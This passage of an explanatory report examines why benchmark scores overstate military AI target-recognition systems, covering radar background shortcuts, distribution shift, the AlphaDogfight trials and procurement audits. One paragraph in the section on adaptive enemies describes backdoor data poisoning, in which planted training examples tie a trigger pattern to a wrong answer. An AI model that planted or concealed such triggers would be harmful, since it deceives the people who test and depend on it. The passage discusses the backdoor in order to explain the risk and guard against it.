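The direction from which the radar views the vehicle, around the circle, matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues trained networks on images from one sixth of the circle and tested them on the rest, and ConvNeXt scored 21%. It scored 88% when the radar switched to a different frequency band, and 83% with a different polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves. The amount of training data doesn't explain the contrast, because the polarisation and depression-angle tests each used 24,361 training images, and ConvNeXt scored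 83% on the first and 43% on the second.

The good polarisation result may have another explanation. The radar recorded several polarisations of the same scenes, so the ground behind each vehicle was probably the same in training and test. A model that used the background to identify the vehicle would still have worked.

These experiments don't measure the effect of changing the angle by a few degrees, because the ATRNet-STAR angles come in steps of 15°. Networks trained on MSTAR still perform well when the angle changes by two degrees, but the clutter in the images contributes to that performance.

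### Forced choice

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels and must divide its confidence among them. It first calculates a raw score z for each class, then usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all the classes).

If the scores for truck, tank and launcher are 4, 1 and 0, the classifier reports a truck with 94% confidence. A vehicle that belongs to none of these classes and matches them all badly might score −6, −9 and −10. The classifier would again report a truck with 94% confidence, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores and doesn't take into account that all the matches were poor.

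*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study of AI testing for the US Air Force, says that models do not detect when conditions fall outside their training data. It gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will still make predictions in that weather.

Gaps in training data can also make a model apply some labels to the wrong objects. Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicle types, 30 with images at two angles and ten with images at only one, then tested them on those ten at the missing angle. When the ten had training images only at 15° and were tested at 60°, accuracy on them was 9.0%. It was 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images at 60°, so adding 60° images of the other 30 made the networks worse at recognizing the ten at that angle.

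The networks labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30 better-covered vehicles, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. They had apparently learned that any image that looked like a 60° view must show one of the vehicles they had trained on at 60°. When the gap was 15°, accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

This is a problem for intelligence work because armed forces tend to have many images of their own and older vehicles but few of an enemy's newest ones. The system would identify most vehicles correctly but mislabel the new ones as familiar types. Shaya calls such misidentifications confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. Simpson's account of an overconfident program is better evidence on that point.

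### An enemy who adapts

Unlike weather or terrain, an enemy can choose the conditions a detector faces, so the detector's score in its worst condition matters more than its average. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in 19 out of 20 equally common conditions and 10% in the last, perhaps under a certain kind of netting. Its average is 91%. An enemy who discovers the netting will use it every time, and the detector will find only 10% of the vehicles.

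Shortcuts make a model easier to fool. If it relies partly on the ground to recognize a vehicle, the enemy may be able to fool it by moving the vehicle to different ground, without disguising it.

The National Academies describe two ways an adversary can use camouflage, concealment and deception. The adversary can mislead a system in use, as in the Marines' trial, without breaking into its computers. The same methods can also corrupt the data the system learns from, both before fielding and during retraining. For example, if decoys regularly appear in the imagery analysts collect, the next version may learn to identify them as the real thing.

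The most troublesome form of data poisoning is a backdoor, in which the adversary plants training examples that link a chosen pattern to a wrong answer. The model behaves normally until that pattern appears on a mission. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, and the National Academies consider testing for every possible trigger intractable.

### Do more data and larger models remove the problem?

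A common reply is that these failures are limited to small datasets and old networks, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues this in detail. Developers now standardise brightness and train on randomly altered copies of each image, so a crude clue such as overall brightness is hard to exploit. They also usually adapt a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general collection of images. A shortcut that works for tanks is unlikely to work across a thousand other categories, so pretraining should favour features of the objects themselves.

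The MSTAR shortcut persisted through most of these measures. Shaya standardised the contrast of every image, shifted and flipped the training images at random, and started from a network pretrained on photographs. The network could still identify the vehicle from the clutter, because the clutter's texture is informative as well as its brightness.

More variety in the training data should help if it includes the conditions of use, as Maven's partial recovery in Ukraine suggests. But variety across five kinds of site did not remove the background shortcut from ATRNet-STAR. When Shaya mixed all the sites in both training and test, a network with no view of the vehicle still scored 63.3%. More training angles didn't help either when the number of images stayed the same. At a gap of 15°, networks averaged 57.9% with one training angle and 56.3% with three, because each extra angle left fewer images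 from the most useful one. Adding images along with angles might work better.

Neither team trained on four kinds of site and tested on the fifth, which would have directly tested the effect of variety. Such data is also slow to collect. ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years, even though Liu and colleagues could hire the vehicles and place them where they wanted.

There is good evidence that scale helps with photographs. D'Amour and colleagues compared their network with a larger one pretrained on about 300 million images. Accuracy rose from 19.7 to 55.5% on the heavily pixelated photographs and from 25.9 to 52.0% on a separate set showing objects in unusual settings, but by only ten points on ordinary photographs. The larger model's accuracy was still 31 points lower on the pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones, and copies of it still varied far more on corrupted images than on ordinary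 ones.

The radar evidence is more mixed. Liu and colleagues compared SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with HiViT, which has the same architecture but no radar pretraining.

| Change between training and test | HiViT | SARATR-X | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random split | 86.8% | 96.4% | 9.6 |
| New frequency band | 70.7% | 89.2% | 18.5 |
| New polarisation | 67.1% | 84.6% | 17.5 |
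| New depression angles | 31.4% | 39.9% | 8.5 |
| New directions | 22.8% | 26.4% | 3.6 |
| New scenes | 15.8% | 19.5% | 3.7 |

Radar pretraining improved every score, but it helped least with new scenes and new directions, where the models were already weakest. HDANet, a network that also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, had the best ordinary-image result in new scenes at 33.6%, close to the 30.8% that Shaya reached by cutting away the outer background. Both methods target the shortcut directly, but the models still get about two in three answers wrong.

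Shaya also argues that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 5.9 points higher than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and 4.2 points higher on ATRNet-STAR. Those figures show that SARATR-X can extract more information from the ground, but not that it uses more of it when the vehicle is visible. A better test is how much each network's score improves in new scenes when the background is removed. SARATR-X gained 9.3 points and ConvNeXt 8.0, a difference small enough to be chance. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on photographs made a small ConvNeXt less dependent on MSTAR clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%, although clutter remained its largest influence.

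The radar results are therefore strong evidence against relying on current radar models in new scenes, but weak evidence about what much larger models could do. SARATR-X was trained on less than a thousandth as many images as the large photograph model. Closing that gap would require collecting new images, because Liu and colleagues found fewer than 200,000 usable target images in all the public radar datasets, and most showed ships.

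## Does a high benchmark score show a general capability?

A network that scores 99% on MSTAR can identify ten vehicle types in radar images of a grass field. People often say that such a system recognises vehicles, a broader claim that may be true but depends on assumptions the score can't test.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a detector gets 92% of the images in a dataset D right. Anyone who concludes that it can recognise vehicles on a mission is assuming that the score is accurate, that D fairly samples its stated task, that this task matches the mission, and that the result carries over to conditions missing from D. All four assumptions have to hold, so someone who is 90% sure of each, given the ones before it, should be only 66% sure of the conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a similar series of assumptions for machine-learning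 benchmarks in general, adapted from validity theory, which psychologists and educational testers use to work out what a test score means.

A score is accurate if it is close to what the model would get on an unlimited number of similar images. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together guarantee accuracy: the test images had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Frames from one drone flight break the independence condition, since a thousand frames of the same parked truck amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

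A score also depends on the labels and the scoring rule. About 20% of ImageNet's photographs could reasonably have more than one label, so the ImageNet competition accepted any answer that included the assigned label among five guesses. Under that rule, a model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. To show that a score is accurate, a tester needs a record of who had access to the test data, a check on the labels and a margin of error.

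Whether D is a representative sample of its stated task depends on how its makers chose the images. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "content validity" for whether a test covers the full scope of a task or only the part that is easy to measure. ImageNet's makers dropped photographs when the annotators disagreed about the label, which made the labels more reliable but probably removed some of the harder images. A team that discards drone frames that its annotators can't label will make its test easier in the same way. The evidence for this step is a description of how the team collected D, with image counts by vehicle type, angle, distance and weather.

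Even a well-sampled task can differ from the mission. Naming the vehicle in a cropped image is much easier than finding launchers in ten hours of video. A tester can try several systems on both tasks and see whether those with higher benchmark scores also help analysts find more launchers. Evaluations that involve people are less common than technical ones. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included a human-centred evaluation and 15% did both.

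Applying a benchmark result to new conditions requires either a test in those conditions or a good argument that they make no difference. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines safety claims about self-driving cars and treats the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to operate, as part of the claim. On that view, "it recognises vehicles" is incomplete without the conditions in which it does so.

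### The same model in summer and winter

Averages make failures in new conditions hard to see. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's images are temperate and 10% are snowy, and a model gets 92% of the temperate ones and 30% of the snowy ones right. Its score is

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 30% = 86%.

In winter use, with the proportions reversed, the same model scores

0.1 × 92% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%.

The model is no worse than before in either kind of weather. The whole 50-point fall comes from the mix of images.

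A buyer who sees only the 86% can't predict this fall. A model that gets 86% right in both kinds of weather would have the same benchmark score and lose nothing in winter. An average can even favour the wrong model, as with model B here:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperate images | 92% | 95% |
| Snowy images | 30% | 10% |
| Benchmark score, 10% snowy | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Winter use, 90% snowy | 36.2% | 18.5% |

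Model B scores higher than model A on the benchmark because it is slightly more accurate on temperate images, which count nine times as heavily as snowy ones. In winter, it is about half as accurate as model A.

Publishing a separate score for each condition would solve much of this problem with little extra effort. Buyers could then weight the scores by the weather they expect. Model A, for example, would average 61% if half the images were snowy. This works only if snow on the mission looks like snow in the benchmark.

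### New test sets for an old benchmark

A model's score can drop on newly collected test images, even without a change of season. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's test images as closely as they could. They collected photographs with similar upload dates from the same website, gave online workers the original labelling instructions, and then tested existing models on 10,000 new images.

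Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made ImageNet famous, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point. Researchers might also have tuned their models to the old test set over the years, but this should have made newer models lose more, and they lost slightly less. The remaining explanation was a small difference between the two sets of images. When the team kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models' scores almost exactly matched the originals.

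A buyer should therefore be wary of the absolute score. A slight change in how people selected photographs lowered these models' scores by more than ten points, even though the task and the source of the images stayed the same. A military benchmark involves many similar choices, such as how blurred a frame can be before annotators reject it.

The order of the models, on the other hand, barely changed. A straight line described the relationship well:

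new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

Because the slope is above one, each extra point on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. The benchmark had overstated the models' accuracy but ranked them correctly.

### When a better model stays better

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on new data. The table gives R², which is 1 when a straight line predicts the new accuracy perfectly and 0 when the line does not help predict it.

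| Training data | What changed in the test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Re-collected images | 0.996 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera sites | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Random noise | 0.44 |

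The satellite result is the most relevant to military imagery, and it is encouraging. A buyer who chose among those 162 models by their ordinary test scores would have chosen well for later years and for the worst-scoring region.

A good ranking still doesn't give the accuracy to expect in the field. Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simple mathematical model of two classes. In it, a shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the random spread within each class by γ. With many image features, the relationship is approximately

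Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 92% becomes about 1.4. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 92% accuracy on familiar data gets 84% on new data, and one with 97% gets 91%. If the ratio is 0.2, the same two models get 61% and 65%. The better model wins in both cases, but the benchmark can't show which case applies.

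Finding the ratio normally requires labelled images from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that partly avoids this need. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels, and uses the trend in agreement to estimate the trend in accuracy. On datasets where accuracy closely followed a straight line, agreement followed a line with the same slope and offset. Agreement did not follow a line on datasets where accuracy failed to, which gives a tester some warning that the estimate may be unreliable. The method could be useful to armed forces because unlabelled video of a new region is much cheaper than labelled video, but it was tested on image-classification benchmarks rather than military data.

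### When the ranking breaks down

In one of Miller's tests, networks had to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in their training data. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and accuracy on the training hospitals' slides gave almost no indication of which networks could handle those differences.

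An enemy can also change how models rank. The formula for the straight line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy in new conditions assumes that the shift in conditions does not depend on the particular models. Miller and colleagues show that the relationship can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. An army that studies a detector before designing its camouflage is in roughly the same position as that adversary.

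Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that some of the reassuring trends come from averaging. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, then searched the new data for images on which the usual relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data reversed. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that scored better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on that subset.

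The reversal also occurred in photographs from wildlife cameras. The correlation was 0.89 across all the images from a new site but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, in which animals were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared. Models A and B in the winter example behave the same way.

The team searched for the worst subsets, so the size of those subsets doesn't show how often a real deployment would resemble one. On a set of sketches, the method found a clear reversal in only 6% of the images. But the team selected images with one group of models and confirmed the result on another, so the reversals weren't an accident of the search. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation.

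Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label errors combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

Rankings are even less useful when a buyer is choosing a pretrained model to retrain on new data for a new task. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith et al., 2019) did find a correlation of 0.96 between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy after such retraining, but all 12 of its datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did.

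Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, ran the same test on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as diagnosing eye disease. Among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, ten extra points on ImageNet came with about three extra points on images of human proteins, one on wildlife photographs, and half a point or less on the other four datasets. Scores on one of those four, a set of satellite images, were already between 98 and 99%, so they could hardly have risen further. Scores on the eye scans did have room to improve, and more training data and more varied image alterations raised them where newer architectures had not.

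Evaluators should rank candidate models for a drone detector on drone images from several regions and seasons, with separate scores for each. A high rank on a general photograph benchmark is weak evidence by comparison.

### The 5–0 dogfight

In August 2020, Falco, a program from Heron Systems, beat an experienced US F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. DARPA ran the contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, partly to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat at all. The result is a good test of how well a simulation score predicts performance in real flight, because the Air Force later flew AI agents in a real aircraft.

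The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and hosted the contest for eight teams, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by DeMay, White and colleagues of APL. Each fight was between two simulated F-16s, which started from neutral positions at various altitudes. Falco was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) over at least 4 billion training examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. It turned hard at its opponent and fired very accurately as the two aircraft approached each other. The pilot, call sign Banger, had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade these attacks, but never fired a shot, the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports.

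The conditions favoured the software. Falco had what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information", so it didn't need to find the other aircraft or estimate its movements from imperfect sensors. The organisers tried to compensate by showing the pilot matching information in a virtual-reality headset, but he still had to read it from a display and fly with a joystick, without the physical sensations of a real cockpit. Human pilots also pointed out at the time that Falco's near-collisions would have broken the rules for real training fights, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*.

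Five fights against one pilot is a small sample, but Falco had also shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times. It was clearly very good at the task in the simulator. These results are weaker evidence that it would do well in air combat more broadly or in a real aircraft. Justin Mock, a DARPA official and fighter pilot, told C4ISRNET that the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario". DARPA officials also said during the broadcast that AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand over control in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

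### From the simulator to the X-62A

The programme then addressed some of the missing conditions. A 2021 press release from Johns Hopkins APL describes simulated fights of two aircraft against one, with plans for two against two. The laboratory added missiles and safety considerations, and began putting the algorithms on small unmanned aircraft before anyone tried them on a full-sized aircraft.

By 2023, AI agents were flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots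 on board could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

The 5–0 win in simulation correctly suggested that the approach was worth pursuing. About three years later, machine-learning agents were dogfighting in a real aircraft.

The win gave little indication of how much work remained. The number of changed lines gives some idea of the effort, though Kohler doesn't say how many corrected the agents' behaviour and how many adapted the software around them. The Air Force announcement gives no score for the real dogfights, so it is unclear whether the agents kept their advantage over human pilots. It also doesn't specify whether the X-62A found its opponent with its own sensors or was given the position. If it was given the position, the tests left out one of the hardest parts of real combat. The flights are good evidence that learned software can control a fighter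 safely under supervision, but only weak evidence of how it would perform against an enemy.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks became common partly to guard against exaggerated claims. In 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. After years of unmet promises like this, DARPA needed a way to tell whether anything had improved. In the late 1980s it began promoting shared tasks with public training data and hidden test data, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount.

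Using benchmarks to guide research has worked. The winning error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and techniques that succeeded there spread through the rest of machine learning. A long-running benchmark for predicting the shapes of proteins led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. Methods that rank higher on one dataset often rank higher on others, which helps to explain this success.

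The breadth of general-purpose models is stronger evidence of general capability. The leading models of late 2026 do many tasks well, including programming, mathematics and interpreting images, often without special training for each one. A shortcut that works on one dataset can't explain success across so many different tasks.

Individual benchmarks for language models are often weak. Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed 445 of them, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many are "largely useless". That seems too harsh for benchmarks in general, given how well rankings have held up for image models. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that missing statistics don't make every reported difference noise.

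A model's general capability doesn't show how well it will do on a particular sensor, especially radar, where public training images are scarce. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) found that the best models of the time scored close to the maximum on standard object-recognition tests but were still brittle in practice. They proposed photographs of household objects from different parts of the world as a more realistic test. Today's models may well be much less brittle, but a buyer would need results from the actual sensor to know.

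### Evidence for a particular military use

A benchmark score is a good reason to try one model before another, but it does not show that a detector helps analysts find missile launchers in winter drone video. Showing that requires results on video from the camera the unit will use, with separate scores for each kind of weather and terrain, weighted by how often the unit expects to meet them. It also requires comparing analysts with and without the detector, because a detector with a high score may still slow analysts down with false alarms.

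Project Maven did some of this. The National Academies report that the Maven team tested each model in the laboratory, then connected to the wider system, and then on live flights. There were no formal performance requirements, so the team and the users decided together whether a model had done well enough under operational conditions, compared with existing methods that didn't use AI. These tests were much closer to the mission than a benchmark. But Manson reports that the team lacked a baseline for human performance, so the comparison was probably rough.

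Field records can also help if they show how often an event could have happened as well as how often it did. Lin and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, whose crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven and the kind of roads. Maven's daily target counts from Ukraine also lack this kind of context.

The National Academies also endorse a recommendation from a US national commission on AI that requirements should be testable and describe "realistic operational performance". The launcher detector, for example, might be required to find at least 80% of launchers in snow-covered farmland by day, using the unit's own camera, with no more than two false alarms for each launcher found.

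## How do claims about military AI become inflated in procurement?

Few claims about a detector start out exaggerated. An engineer who reports that a model finds 92% of launchers usually also states the weather, the sensor and the number of images. People tend to drop these details as the claim moves from the developer's report to a demonstration, a budget request and a contract, because each new reader wants a shorter version. Similarly, in press coverage of Maven, a 60% score for recognising tanks in a 2024 report had become a 60% score for "objects" by 2026.

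### From the laboratory to the unit

Suppose engineers have tested a system that detects launchers in drone video, both in summer and in snow. The claim about what it can do might then change as follows, without anyone lying.

| Stage | Claim | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' report | Finds 92% of launchers in clear summer daylight and 35% in snow; flags 2% of other vehicles | Nothing important |
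| Brochure | "92% detection rate" | Snow and false alarms |
| Demonstration | Finds all eight launchers on the contractor's course | Unfamiliar ground |
| Budget request | "Proven automatic target recognition" | Every number |
| Contract | "90% accuracy" | The conditions and the meaning of accuracy |
| Unit in winter | Finds about one launcher in three | |

An advertised figure can be too high even for the conditions the system was trained in. A developer who tests on several sets of images will be tempted to advertise the best result. If a detector finds 80% of launchers in the long run and the developer tests it on ten sets of images, each showing 50 launchers, the highest score will be about 88% on average, purely by chance. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests the developer ran and see all the results.

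In a demonstration, the contractor often picks the day, the ground and the vehicles, and can rehearse. If the training images came from the same ground, the detector may be relying on the background, as networks did with the MSTAR radar images. Finding eight launchers there is decent evidence that the camera, software and display work together, but not that the detector works in snow. Spectators may also forget the limits organisers stated. A DARPA official stressed that Falco's 5–0 dogfight win came in a "limited area", yet one headline described a "flawless victory" over a human pilot without mentioning that the fight was simulated.

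By the time the contract requires "90% accuracy", the figure no longer protects the buyer, because a program that never reports a launcher would meet it wherever launchers are rare.

A better requirement can still fail if the contractor supplies the test video. Suppose the contract allows two false alarms for each launcher found, and the detector finds 90% of launchers. If launchers are 1% of the vehicles, as on the mission, the detector passes only if it wrongly flags at most 1.8% of the other vehicles. If launchers are 10% of the vehicles in the contractor's video, it can wrongly flag 20% of the others and still pass. On the mission, that detector would raise 22 false alarms for each launcher it found.

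### What GAO found in 13 AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines how US agencies handle these steps. It covers 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the cases for variety, so the findings show what can go wrong but not how often.

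The Pentagon first funded Maven, one of the four military cases, without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliveries. If a vendor's performance claims aren't in the contract, the vendor doesn't breach it by failing to meet them. The officials are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

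The case closest to a failure outside training conditions involves a model that FEMA, the US disaster agency, bought to assess building damage from aerial images. FEMA officials found that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected further errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They suggested accuracy improvements to the vendor but kept no record of doing so. FEMA then used the same vendor for another 12 months, so staff in another part of the country could have relied on the model without warning of these problems. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026. GAO gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the expected errors occurred.

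FEMA bought another tool, a generative AI system for disaster planning, through an existing contract because it had a deadline and awarding a new contract would have taken longer. As a result, officials could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award. Staff at every agency GAO consulted found it hard to decide how to test AI before and after purchase, and some agencies lacked technical experts who could judge vendors' proposals.

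The White House budget office had already issued guidance in April 2025 telling agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot access and that is as similar as possible to the data in use. This would deal with the contractor's unrepresentative video, provided the agency has suitable data of its own.

Claims about a system are harder to check when the buyer lacks data rights. FEMA had not obtained certain rights when it awarded the damage-assessment contract, so it could not share the model's outputs with state and federal partners, who might have spotted errors in their own areas. Maven officials held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training. A buyer without rights to the model or its training data may also have to pay the original vendor for every adaptation. Licences alone can be expensive. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software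 on its XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

The Pentagon can buy prototypes through "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from federal procurement rules and can lead to production. In July 2025 it signed four of these, each worth up to $200 million, with leading AI companies. Such agreements attract firms that avoid ordinary government contracts, but GAO warns that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. The buyer can still write demanding tests into the agreement.

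None of the four agencies' policies required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI. Veterans Affairs, for example, retired a suicide-prevention tool in 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Officials did not record the lessons, although the department had several similar projects. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

Maven also provided one of the better examples in the review. Its officials gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. This lets a buyer use its own test results instead of the vendors' figures, at fairly low cost.

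An earlier review, the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), mentions acquisition in its full title but doesn't cover it. The evaluators found the AI office's policy work so far behind that they examined only strategy and policy, and left acquisition for a possible later study. A directive defining the office's role was due by June 2022 but was still a draft two years later. Officials said the lack of policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what.

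The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It supplied a newly approved plan to carry out its AI strategy and said the missing policy was coming. The evaluation is good evidence that responsibilities were unclear, but it does not assess whether the AI the office bought worked as promised.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Civilian security screening offers a direct comparison between a vendor's claims and later results. Evolv sells walk-through scanners for schools, hospitals and stadiums, and more than 800 US schools use them. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of deceptive marketing.

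According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which was later used to stab a student. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. After the stabbing, school officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The agency's summary doesn't define that rate, but it probably means that about half of the people without weapons set off the alarm, since it is hard to believe that half of the alarms at a school entrance found real weapons.

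A scanner set to miss fewer weapons usually raises more false alarms, so a buyer needs to know both rates at the same setting. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but warned that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and might require more staff. Schools that had bought the scanners to save labour needed this information before they signed the contract.

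Evolv replied that it was "pleased that the FTC did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to the news site PYMNTS, and argued that the agency was concerned with its marketing. The reply is partly fair, because the settlement lets the company keep selling scanners, which may well detect many weapons, and no court tried the allegations. But Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, describes the first count of the complaint as an accusation that Evolv made false and unsubstantiated claims about how effective the scanner was.

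The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarms, labour costs or test results. Test results matter because a buyer may treat an outside test or approval as conclusive. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that the company had also made false claims about government approvals. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) reached the federal court in Massachusetts on 5 December.

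Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts, but only those signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Government Technology reports that Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal in 2024, while the investigation was under way. That deal appears to have been signed too late to qualify.

The dispute was partly about whether Evolv sold a "weapons detection" system, as it insisted, or a metal detector. The complaint, which the digital rights group EFF quotes, called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metallic things. The term "weapons detection" describes what the buyer wants rather than what the machine senses. A school told that it was buying a metal detector would have had reason to expect alarms from laptops.

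### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. The order describes the new term as a better match for the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). On 13 November, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supports Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office.

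The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, explained the office's new name in an announcement reproduced in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Cameron Stanley, who oversees the office, called the name "a clear signal" of the department's direction and added, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes."

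The White House's reasoning is somewhat persuasive for the most capable general-purpose models, which do far more than the AI of a decade ago. But the order covers much more than those models. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines "super intelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it covers even a program that only finds trucks in summer fields.

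Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass people at almost everything. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the government's term "more aspirational than accurate". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use the term only for leading language models at or near that level.

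*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the name change marks no technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations as they were. The department announced that current programmes would continue uninterrupted. A detector that failed in snow on 12 November, before the change, would therefore still have failed in snow on 14 November. The new name, even if it sounds boastful, doesn't show whether the office's systems work or have improved.

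Stanley's remark about prototypes is a factual claim. The department could support it by listing which systems have left the prototype stage, what tests they passed and under what conditions, but the announcement doesn't include this information.

Vincent also reports that the office's redesigned website names only two officials and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to check a claim about Maven, because they need to know who is responsible for it.

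### Failed prototypes and overstated claims

A poor result doesn't show that anyone exaggerated, because engineers build prototypes partly to find out what fails. Reviewers can identify exaggeration by comparing what the seller claimed with the evidence the seller had at the time.

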